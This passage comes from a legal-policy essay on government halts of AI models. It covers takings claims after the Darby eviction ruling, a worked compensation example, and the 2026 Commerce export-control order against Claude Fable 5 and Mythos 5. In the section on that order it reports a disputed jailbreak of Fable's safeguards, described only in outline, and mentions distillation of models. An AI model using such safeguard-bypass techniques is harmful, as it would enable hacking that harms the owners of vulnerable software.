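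That comparison is persuasive, but it leaves unclear which eviction delays require compensation. Every eviction takes time, and a state that adds a month's notice also keeps an unwanted tenant in place. The majority treated the CDC's complete ban as "highly unusual" and declined to say which lesser delays would count.

Courts disagree about eviction bans. The Jenner & Block law-firm alert *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings Case* notes that the Ninth Circuit relied on *Yee* to reject a claim over Los Angeles's ban, while the Eighth Circuit, like the Federal Circuit, followed *Cedar Point* instead. In 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the Los Angeles case.

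None of this helps the owner of a closed gym much, because he could still lock the door and decide who came in. He kept the right to exclude people even though he had lost the use of the building.

### The authorization puzzle

In *Darby*, the government also told the Court of Federal Claims that it owed the landlords nothing because the CDC had never had the power to ban evictions. This was awkward because the government had spent months telling judges that the CDC did have that power, and had lost.

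The argument relies on an old rule that only an authorized act can be a taking. Congress controls federal spending, so an official who acts without its authority cannot commit the government to pay. In 1910 the Supreme Court applied the rule to an agency that rented all of a building except the basement, then used the basement anyway. Congress had fixed the rent and made clear it would pay no more, so the owners could not recover anything extra.

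The majority in *Darby* assumed that the ban was unlawful but held that it was still "authorized" for the purposes of a takings claim. It reasoned that officials act for the government when they carry out their normal duties and try in good faith to apply a statute, unless Congress has expressly forbidden what they do. It relied mainly on a 1998 case about drilling permits, in which the Federal Circuit allowed a takings claim even if officials had denied a permit because they misread the law. The majority thought the ban met this test because controlling disease is the CDC's job, three Supreme Court justices had accepted the agency's reading of the statute, and Congress itself had once extended the ban. It also thought it would be perverse if officials could occupy property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because the occupation was unlawful.

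Judge Dyk dissented. He read a century of Supreme Court decisions as allowing compensation only when the statute itself authorized the agency's action. A mistake about the facts or another law might not defeat a claim, but exceeding the statute would. He also thought the CDC had gone well outside its normal duties, since the Supreme Court had called its claim of power "unprecedented". He warned that the government might owe more than $50 billion in this case alone, and that fear of such bills would deter agencies from starting legitimate programs. Landlords already had a remedy, he wrote, because they could have asked a court to stop the eviction ban. The *Darby* plaintiffs never did so, and filed their claim for money almost a year after the ban began.

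The older cases favor Dyk, and several state his rule plainly. His point about remedies is less convincing. The landlords who sued to stop the ban won in May 2021, but stays kept it in force until late August. During those months, even a landlord with a correct legal argument could not remove a tenant who wasn't paying.

The government asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear the case, but the judges refused 7–3 in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025). Judge Chen, who voted with the majority, thought both readings of "authorized" were reasonable and called the case "an ideal vehicle" for the Supreme Court to choose between them. The U.S. government (2025) obtained extra time to seek Supreme Court review but let the final deadline of 3 November pass, according to Poist's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (2025), written for a landlords'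 association that had once been a plaintiff.

The rule matters for AI halts because a clear statute supplies exactly the authority that a takings claim needs. A halt statute could therefore protect an order from being struck down while making it easier for the developer to demand payment. How much easier depends on which judge is right:

| Kind of order | Can a court strike it down for lack of authority? | Can the developer claim a taking under the *Darby* majority's rule? | Under Dyk's rule? |
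|---|---|---|---|
| Halt within the terms of a clear halt statute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improvised order, issued in good faith as part of the agency's normal duties but later held unlawful | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order that Congress had expressly forbidden | Yes | No | No |

Under Dyk's rule, a government that replaces improvised orders with a halt statute takes on a new risk of having to pay compensation. Under the majority's rule, which binds the Court of Federal Claims for now, many improvised orders already carry that risk, and courts may also strike them down. Fear of takings claims is therefore a weaker reason to avoid a clear statute than it was before 2024. Showing that the halt was authorized defeats only one of the government's defenses, and a developer must still show that the halt took its property.

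### What the landlords may receive

The 2024 ruling decided only that the landlords' complaint, if true, described a taking. The court sent the case back for further proceedings without finding that any landlord was owed money, although the trade publication Multifamily Dive describes the ruling as holding the government liable.

The landlords and the government are now negotiating. The Associated Press's *Landlords want to be paid for pandemic losses* (2026) reported in May that more than 1,500 owners hoped to recover up to $1.5 billion. By the end of August there were 2,633 claims, and the deadline to join had passed. Earlier complaints had asked for $26 billion, but a lawyer for the landlords told Multifamily Dive he expected the government to pay closer to $1 billion. That would average about $380,000 a claim.

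One dispute is over when the losses ended. The ban expired in August 2021, but the same lawyer told Multifamily Dive that some landlords then had to wait about six months for a court date. Another dispute is over the rental aid that Congress provided. Tenants' advocates say that landlords have already been paid, while landlords reply that much of the aid came late or never reached them. The Federal Circuit majority observed that if the aid had reached every unpaid landlord, there might have been little left to sue over.

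### A worked example: halting a model for 45 and 90 days

Suppose the government halts a developer's main model on the day of its release. All the figures here are invented. The developer expects to sell access to the model for 540 days, until a newer one replaces it, and to earn $5 million a day after costs, or $2.7 billion in total. It expects another $2.7 billion from its other products over the same period.

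The halt costs it more than the days it is closed, because some customers sign contracts with rivals and don't come back. After a 45-day halt, the model earns $4.5 million a day for the remaining 495 days. After 90 days, it earns only $3.5 million a day for the remaining 450. (The FRONTIER Act, one of the halt bills of 2026, uses the same two periods.)

| | 45-day halt | 90-day halt |
|---|---|---|
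| Earnings lost during the halt | $225 million | $450 million |
| Earnings lost afterwards | $247.5 million | $675 million |
| Total loss | $472.5 million | $1.125 billion |
| Share of the model's expected earnings | 17.5% | 41.7% |
| Share of the developer's expected earnings from all products | 8.8% | 20.8% |

Doubling the length of the halt more than doubles the loss, which would matter to the developer's claim.

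Neither halt is a physical taking. The developer keeps its model, its computers and control of its building, like the raisin grower who may not sell. A halt would become a physical taking if officials carried away the only copy of the model's weights or required the developer to hand them over for the government's own use. Sending inspectors to check that the model is off would be less likely to count as a taking, because the Supreme Court wrote in *Cedar Point* that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when the government makes them a condition of a permit or license.

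The developer has not suffered a total loss either, since it keeps 82.5% of the model's expected earnings after the shorter halt and 58.3% after the longer one. It could fairly object that the Supreme Court assumed in *Tahoe-Sierra* that land would regain its value, while a frontier model becomes outdated. A 540-day halt would wipe out the model's commercial life. Even then, the developer might not be owed compensation, because the Court warned in *Lucas* that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should know that new rules may make their property worthless. The Court has never decided how that warning applies to software.

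The 45-day claim would almost certainly fail under the remaining test, *Penn Central*. In 2011 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by an apartment owner who had lost 18% of his property's value because of a temporary federal restriction. A loss of 41.7% is more serious, though courts have often denied compensation for larger ones. The developer would also argue for measuring the loss against the model alone, and the government for measuring it against the whole business, which would halve the percentage.

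A halt statute would make it harder for developers to argue that a halt upset their reasonable expectations. A developer that trains its model after the statute passes knows that a halt is possible and can plan for it. One that trained its model before anyone had suggested such a power has a better argument. For the same reason, an improvised order is more likely to upset reasonable expectations than an order under an established statute.

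The character of the action depends on whether the danger is real. A developer builds the model that the government wants to stop, whereas a gym owner in 2020 had done nothing to create the virus. The closest precedent may be *Rith Energy v. United States* (2001). Federal officials had suspended a coal company's mining permit under a law that let them halt mining that endangered the public. The Federal Circuit denied compensation because the mining would very probably have polluted local water with acid. If tests show that the halted model helps people make biological weapons, the developer should lose for similar reasons, even after 90 days. If the government was wrong about the danger, or spared an equally dangerous rival, the 90-day claim becomes serious, though still more likely to fail than succeed.

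### What a compensation clause would change

A legislature can choose to compensate losses even when the Constitution doesn't require it. A halt statute might include this invented clause: "The government shall reimburse a developer's documented costs of keeping staff and equipment idle during a halt, unless tests confirm the danger that the Secretary found." If those costs were $1 million a day and the danger proved false, the developer in the example would receive $45 million after 45 days or $90 million after 90 days. The larger payment would cover well under a tenth of its total loss, but either would probably be much more than it would win in court.

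New Jersey's emergency law required payment for property that officials took or used, so it did not cover a gym that they had only closed. A compensation clause for AI halts would therefore have to require payment for the halt itself and specify whether that includes lost profits.

The clause would also make a halt harder to block. The Supreme Court was willing to rule at once on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills partly because the owners might not be able to recover their losses later. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court said that judges generally have no reason to stop a taking if the owner can get adequate compensation afterwards. A developer could still argue that the Secretary had exceeded her power or violated its right to free speech, but would find it harder to claim that only an immediate court order could protect it from ruin.

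Payment is not a full defense against a takings claim, because judges decide what compensation is "just". If a court found that a halt had taken property, it could award more than the statute provided. Congress might try to avoid this by writing that the statute does not authorize any taking. Under *Darby*, this could defeat a claim for money by placing the taking outside the official's authority. But it would also give the developer a new argument for striking down the halt, and a clear statute is supposed to prevent such arguments.

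The main argument against a compensation clause, made by Dyk, is that an official who must pay for mistakes may hesitate when she ought to act. The invented clause reduces this problem by limiting payment to idle costs and paying nothing when the danger is confirmed. Congress could reduce it further by paying from a separate fund rather than from the budget of the agency that decides whether to order the halt.

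## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, President Trump's Commerce Department used an export-control law to bar foreigners from using two AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The developer, Anthropic, could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

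### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group of customers. A week earlier, President Trump had told agencies to design a system through which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

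The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or letting a foreign national use it. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. The order did not stop Anthropic from training models or serving Americans, but within hours the company shut off both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

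On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Four days later, he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again on 1 July.

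### Two accounts of the danger

The government gave few public reasons for the order. The fullest account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

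Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also said outside and government testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

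Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that halted models for having one would halt the whole industry. This is a good objection to halting models over any jailbreak, but it does not show how dangerous this one was. A technique that exposes minor flaws in one test might expose serious ones elsewhere.

Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports. Anthropic said it would work more closely with the government on testing models before release. Lutnick said the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). The deal doesn't show which account of the jailbreak was right, since Anthropic had strong reasons to settle either way.

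### The legal basis Commerce claimed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually controls an item by putting it on a public list. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

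Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions:

- **15 C.F.R. 744.22** is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and gives notifying a person that a license is required as an example.

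The second provision fits better because Congress expressly approved this kind of letter. But it covers only technologies the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. Fable and Mythos were three days old, so Commerce would have had to show that an earlier, broader identification covered them.

To reach foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But the company still has to release something. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

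| What Anthropic would be exporting | Whom a control would cut off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees with access to them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Commerce restricted the models without naming any kind of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

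The first theory would probably have justified restricting employees who handled the weights, though Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be best able to fix the flaw. Only the third theory clearly supports an order this broad.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

A Fable user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, code or design. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that they are still on the BIS website.

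In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. Like the Senate's vote against OSHA's vaccine rule, the House's vote is weak evidence of what an older law means. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence against the government.

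The government could have answered that a foreign laboratory can copy much of Fable's ability without receiving the weights, by sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it to its models. The Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That is a good reply for foreigners in the United States, but it is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Fable's users did not receive object code either, though.

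Distillation also has little to do with the jailbreak Sacks described. Distillation requires asking the model so many questions that limiting heavy use would address much of the risk without cutting off every foreigner.

Rozenshtein's second theory avoids the problem of remote access. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so Anthropic might export technology whenever Fable gives a foreign user working attack code. This theory would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Commerce also never identified which controlled items such answers would help someone develop or use.

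According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed an exemption for widely disseminated software. That claim seems doubtful for a model that runs only on the company's servers. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the exemption covers software that people are free to share, and Fable's users had no copy to share.

### Limits on judicial review

The government's best argument might have been that courts had little power to review the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial-review provisions, which were the basis of the *Loper Bright* ruling. People can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds.

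In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had to show a plain violation of a clear and specific limit in the statute, and that it probably could not. Under that standard, a judge could think that using Fable is probably not an export and still uphold the order. Many of the objections to the order also rest on BIS's regulations and past opinions, which would matter less if the court asked only whether Commerce had clearly violated the statute.

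In the eviction case, the landlords only had to persuade the Supreme Court that the CDC had misread its statute, but a challenger to an export order may have to show that the government's misreading was obvious.

### Applying the earlier rulings

In an ordinary court review, Commerce would have had a stronger textual argument than the CDC had, because Congress had named the interim license requirement. But the court would have had to read "export" and "release" to cover something that BIS had repeatedly said they did not cover. The military-intelligence regulation was a worse fit, because it applies to only a few countries and the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians. The government could argue that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, since a Chinese officer can open an account in Toronto. That may justify strict identity checks, but it is a weak reason to bar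 people whose identity Anthropic has already verified.

BIS exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and restricting a model that can find unknown software flaws fits that mission much better than halting evictions fit the CDC's. But officials seem to have wanted to take an unsafe product off the market. Sacks said they had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw it. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order still allowed Anthropic to serve him. Export law could address only the foreign part of the danger, and the order protected Americans from each other only because Anthropic could not comply without a complete shutdown.

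The precedents are mixed. BIS has controlled encryption and other software for decades, so it was not entering a new field as OSHA arguably was. However, it had never treated access to a model as an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreign person. BIS's earlier opinions would weaken its case, much as the Labor Department's earlier statement about "sweeping health standards" weakened OSHA's. Commerce had also announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era rule controlling model weights, but a change of policy does not show that it lacked the power.

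The comparison with the COVID rulings is weakest on breadth. The Commerce order named one company and two models, whereas the CDC and OSHA each regulated millions of people. Anthropic described Fable as available to hundreds of millions of people, but those people could switch to an older model or a competitor's. A court might well conclude that the major questions doctrine did not apply.

A challenger would respond by asking what else Commerce's reading allows, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction case. If remote use is an export, BIS could require licenses across much of the American cloud industry. This is a strong argument against the government's theory of its power. But the CDC's order was itself enormous, and it is uncertain whether judges would apply the doctrine to a small order just because larger ones might follow.

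An order against one company is also easier to attack as retaliation. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. But DW reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic.

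Courts would probably defer more to Commerce's factual judgments about national security than they did to the CDC's about public health. But a national security rationale does not create a power that Congress has withheld, and the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills on that ground.

Courts have split over a separate national security dispute involving Anthropic. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, after it refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the designation under the first statute, writing that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic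 were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the second, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that restrictions built into Claude created a security risk. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would grant Anthropic's pending request for a rehearing. The second statute expressly allows an agency to exclude a supplier after written findings that this is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably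 available, whereas Commerce had no comparably specific power to shut off a model.

### The Legion lawsuit and what no court decided

Anthropic objected publicly to the Commerce order but complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada.

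Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also relied on a limit that protects "informational materials" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. That limit fit the case poorly because Commerce had relied on a different statute that does not contain it.

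Legion was well placed to show standing because the order directly covered its Canadian developers. Against an American customer with only American staff, the government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, had chosen to cut off access.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a ruling. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, as Michigan did after its limits on restaurants expired.

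An improvised order can therefore achieve much of its purpose even if it would eventually lose in court. A developer that is losing sales every day may prefer a deal to a lawsuit, particularly if it will need the government's goodwill later. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects that Anthropic had to bargain in private, with no published standard for what would make Fable safe enough, and wants Congress to set the rules. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic had similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. The halt bills of 2026 attempt to create such a process.

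No court decided whether using a model over the internet is an export, whether the model itself is controlled technology, or whether Commerce could restrict every foreigner because of a threat from a few countries. No judge examined the evidence about the jailbreak or ruled on whether the order violated freedom of speech. Commerce could send another developer a similar letter, and these questions would still be unanswered.

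## What the rulings have in common and where they differ

No court ruled on the Commerce Department's order, so any forecast of how judges would treat the next AI halt has to rely on their rulings on other emergency measures. The table compares twelve of those measures, including four that courts let stand.

| Measure | Clarity of the statute | Breadth | Time limit | Procedure | Ground of decision | Outcome |
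|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC eviction ban | General: "necessary" health measures | At least 80% of the country | Set and extended by the CDC | Agency order | No statutory authority | Ended |
| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | Emergency power named, vaccination not | 84.2 million workers | Six months | Emergency standard without comments | No statutory authority | Stayed |
| CMS vaccine rule | General: patients' health and safety | About 10 million workers | No end date | Rule without prior comments | Statutory authority found | Allowed |
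| Student debt cancellation | "Waive or modify" named, cancellation not | 43 million borrowers | Permanent relief | Public notice without comments | No statutory authority | Struck down |
| Emergency tariffs | "Regulate" imports named, tariffs not | Most countries | No end date | Presidential declarations | No statutory authority | Struck down |
| Wisconsin's Order 28 | General: "all emergency measures necessary" | Whole state | About a month | No rulemaking | Wrong procedure, no authority | Struck down |
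| Wisconsin's repeated emergencies | Emergency power named | Whole state | 60 days, restarted | No vote by the legislature | Time limit exceeded | Struck down |
| Dane County health orders | General: "all measures necessary" | One county | Successive orders | Local orders backed by an ordinance | Authority and delegation valid | Upheld |
| Michigan governor's orders | Clear but almost unlimited | Whole state | None | Governor's orders | Nondelegation | Act struck down |
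| Kentucky governor's orders | Clear, with biological hazards named | Whole state | Legislature could end them at its next session | Orders filed with a legislative body | Delegation valid | Upheld, except one rule |
| New York's worship limits | Not disputed | 10 or 25 people per service | Tied to local infections | Governor's order | Free exercise of religion | Blocked |
| California's 25% worship cap | Not disputed | Indoor services | Tied to local infections | State order | Free exercise of religion | Left in force |

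### Explicit and narrow

All four federal measures that fell failed because the U.S. Supreme Court did not find the claimed power in the statute. In Michigan, the statute did authorize the governor's actions, but the Michigan Supreme Court struck it down because it gave her too much power.

A power is explicit if the statute leaves no real doubt that it covers the measure, usually because it names the measure. It is narrow if the statute limits when an official may use it, against whom and for how long. A legislature can write a power that is one but not the other. OSHA's emergency power was fairly narrow but did not mention vaccination. Six of the seven justices found Michigan's 1945 act explicit enough, but it had almost no limits. The CDC's quarantine law was neither explicit nor narrow. The drug law in *Touby* was both, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

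The Court's demand for explicit authority can be simple, as in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. Pillsbury's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that if Congress had meant to grant the power to impose tariffs, "it would have done so expressly", as it had in other tariff laws. Officials cannot make up for a lack of explicit authority by acting with restraint. The CDC narrowed its second eviction ban and still lost. Restraint matters more when a challenger claims an individual right, which is partly why California's 25% worship cap survived and New York's ten-person limit did not.

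### Rulings that don't fit

The CMS rule is the clearest exception. It survived even though no statute named vaccination, probably because it modestly extended health conditions that CMS already set. An explicit grant of power seems to matter most when a measure is very large or lies outside the agency's usual work. A small improvised order from an agency with relevant duties might survive without one.

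Officials in Dane County and Kentucky are also exceptions, because they won with broadly worded powers. In both places an elected body had supported them. Kentucky's legislature had recognized the emergency by law, and Dane County's board had passed the ordinance that enforced the health orders. Most of the losing officials had acted after legislators refused or failed to help. Congress had let the eviction ban lapse and never enacted mass debt cancellation, Michigan's legislature had declined to extend the emergency, and Wisconsin's had sued. The courts gave this history limited formal weight, and twelve cases cannot prove that it decided any of them. Still, the pattern is another reason to expect a halt statute to help, since passing one is the clearest support a legislature can give.

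Wisconsin's case shows a risk of narrow statutes. The governor's power was explicit but limited to 60 days, and he lost because he ignored the limit by issuing repeated declarations. A developer could enforce any condition in a halt statute, so an official who lets a 60-day halt run to day 61 could lose a case she would otherwise have won.

### Whether the judges simply followed their politics

A rival explanation is that judges vote along party lines. The Supreme Court split 6–3 over evictions, workplace vaccination and student debt, with the three Democratic appointees dissenting each time. A Democratic administration defended all three measures, although the eviction ban began under President Trump. These cases alone cannot show whether the majority objected to the legal argument or to the president making it.

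The tariff case helps separate the two. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to tax imports under IEEPA (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's opinion against him, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, both Trump appointees, and by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026).

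The same nine justices had decided the student debt case. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh voted against President Biden's plan and for President Trump's tariffs. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson did the reverse. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against both presidents. Party therefore predicts six of the nine justices correctly in both cases, but neither majority could have formed without the other three. (The six may also have had sincere legal reasons, since each side had a serious argument in both cases.)

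The three Democratic appointees did not need the major questions doctrine to reject the tariffs. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's discussion of it, so *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*, a report in the student newspaper TechNews, describes that part of the opinion as a plurality. Some judges could similarly reject an improvised AI order on an ordinary reading of the statute, and others because of the doctrine.

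State judges were not wholly predictable either. Justice Hagedorn voted to uphold Wisconsin's stay-at-home order, then wrote the opinion ending the governor's repeated emergencies. Michigan's justices split 4–3 over the 1945 act but agreed unanimously that the governor could not restart the 28-day clock. Politics clearly affected many votes, particularly in the religion cases, as the studies of federal judges found, but it is a poorer guide to which large federal measures courts would block. Legislatures can win over judges whose votes are in doubt by wording laws clearly.

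### How long each measure lasted

| Measure | Began | Stopped | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC eviction ban | 4 September 2020 | 26 August 2021 | 356, less a gap of a few days |
| Emergency tariffs on most countries | April 2025 | 20 February 2026 | About 320 |
| Wisconsin's repeated emergencies | 30 July 2020 | 31 March 2021 | 244 |
| Michigan's orders after the legislature's extension ended | 30 April 2020 | 2 October 2020 | 155 |
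| New York's worship limits | Early October 2020 | 25 November 2020 | About 50 |
| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | 5 November 2021 | 13 January 2022 | 28 |
| Wisconsin's Order 28 | 24 April 2020 | 13 May 2020 | 19 |
| Student debt cancellation | Announced August 2022 | Blocked before any cancellation | 0 |

The Michigan count ends on the date of the ruling, although the court did not declare the orders ineffective until later that month. OSHA's rule existed for 69 days, but the Fifth Circuit suspended it for 41 of them. The eviction total includes January 2021, when the ban was in force because Congress had extended it. The tariffs over drug trafficking, struck down in the same ruling as the tariffs on most countries, began earlier, in February 2025 for China and in March for Canada and Mexico.

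Half of these measures lasted less than two months and half lasted more than five. Losing in a lower court did not always end them. The eviction ban continued for 113 days, almost a third of its total duration, after the district court in Washington ruled against it. The tariffs also stayed in effect after a federal trade court issued an injunction against them in the spring of 2025.

### The case for improvising

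These delays give officials a reason to act first and defend the order later. President Biden openly took this approach with the renewed eviction ban of August 2021, which lasted 23 days. The tariffs lasted longer and raised a great deal of money. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court overturns Trump's tariffs* (2026) reports that the Court did not order the Treasury to refund about $175 billion and sent the case back for further proceedings. King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President’s IEEPA Tariffs* notes that the president then announced new tariffs under other laws.

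In an AI emergency, even three weeks could be valuable. Engineers could test the model and repair its safeguards, and banks or hospitals could fix the software flaws the model had found. The target of an order may also comply without suing, as Anthropic did. If a dangerous model is about to be released and no halt statute exists, an official might reasonably issue an order even if a court will probably strike it down three months later.

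But she cannot count on having until September. The eviction ban survived by a single vote in June 2021, and OSHA's rule lasted one day before a court suspended it. An AI developer losing millions of dollars a day could sue within hours and afford excellent lawyers. The government's best hope of keeping the order in force would be strong evidence of irreversible danger, which a judge might weigh more heavily than the developer's lost sales. If the evidence were weak, an improvised order might last only days.

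### What a loss costs

A court may strike down the order when the government needs it most. The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban during the Delta surge, and a developer that wins in court could put its model back online the same day. Michigan's governor could switch to the public-health code within days of losing, but an official who has already stretched the most suitable statute to stop a model may have no other law to use.

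A loss also limits future officials. The Supreme Court issued a full opinion in the eviction case. CREFC's *Alert*, written for a real-estate finance association, said the opinion would "give teeth" to the Court's position in the lower courts. The CDC is now unlikely to be able to use the same provision for another measure of that size, even in a deadlier epidemic. Michigan can no longer use its 1945 act for riots or for diseases. If a court had held that using a model over the internet is never an export, Commerce could not later have treated such use as an export to act against a hostile foreign army.

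The loss of trust is harder to measure. Developers currently share test results and submit models for review partly by choice. A company that expects a private shutdown order, with no published standard for lifting it, has a reason to share less. Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely after the Commerce order, but it was bargaining to get its models back, so its promise is weak evidence of what other companies will volunteer.

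### What a court can order after *Trump v. CASA*

How long an unlawful order stays in effect also depends on whom a court can protect from it. Three district judges had issued injunctions protecting everyone in the country from the president's order restricting birthright citizenship. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, they may grant only the kinds of remedy courts of equity gave at the time, which generally protected just the people who sued.

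A court may still give a plaintiff complete relief, even if others benefit. Justice Barrett gave the example of a woman who sues her neighbor for playing loud music at night. The judge can order the neighbor to turn it off, which also benefits the other neighbors, but only the woman who sued can enforce the order.

*CASA* makes little difference to a halt aimed at one company, because the company can sue and win protection for itself. It matters more for a halt on all training above a computing threshold. An injunction for one developer would let it resume training while the halt still bound its rivals, who would have to sue quickly or fall behind.

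They might try a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. The challengers in the citizenship case did this at once, and on 10 July 2025 a judge in New Hampshire protected every affected infant. The Supreme Court held the citizenship order unlawful the following June. But a class must be so large that it would be impractical for every member to join one lawsuit. The companies that train frontier models might be too few to qualify, although their customers could.

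*CASA* expressly left open a remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" improper agency action. Courts have usually read this as letting them vacate, or cancel, a rule for everyone. The district court used this remedy against the eviction ban, so *CASA* would not have prevented that ruling. An appeals court blocked the student debt plan, however, with a nationwide injunction. Today the government could argue that Missouri needed protection only for the roughly five million accounts its loan company handled.

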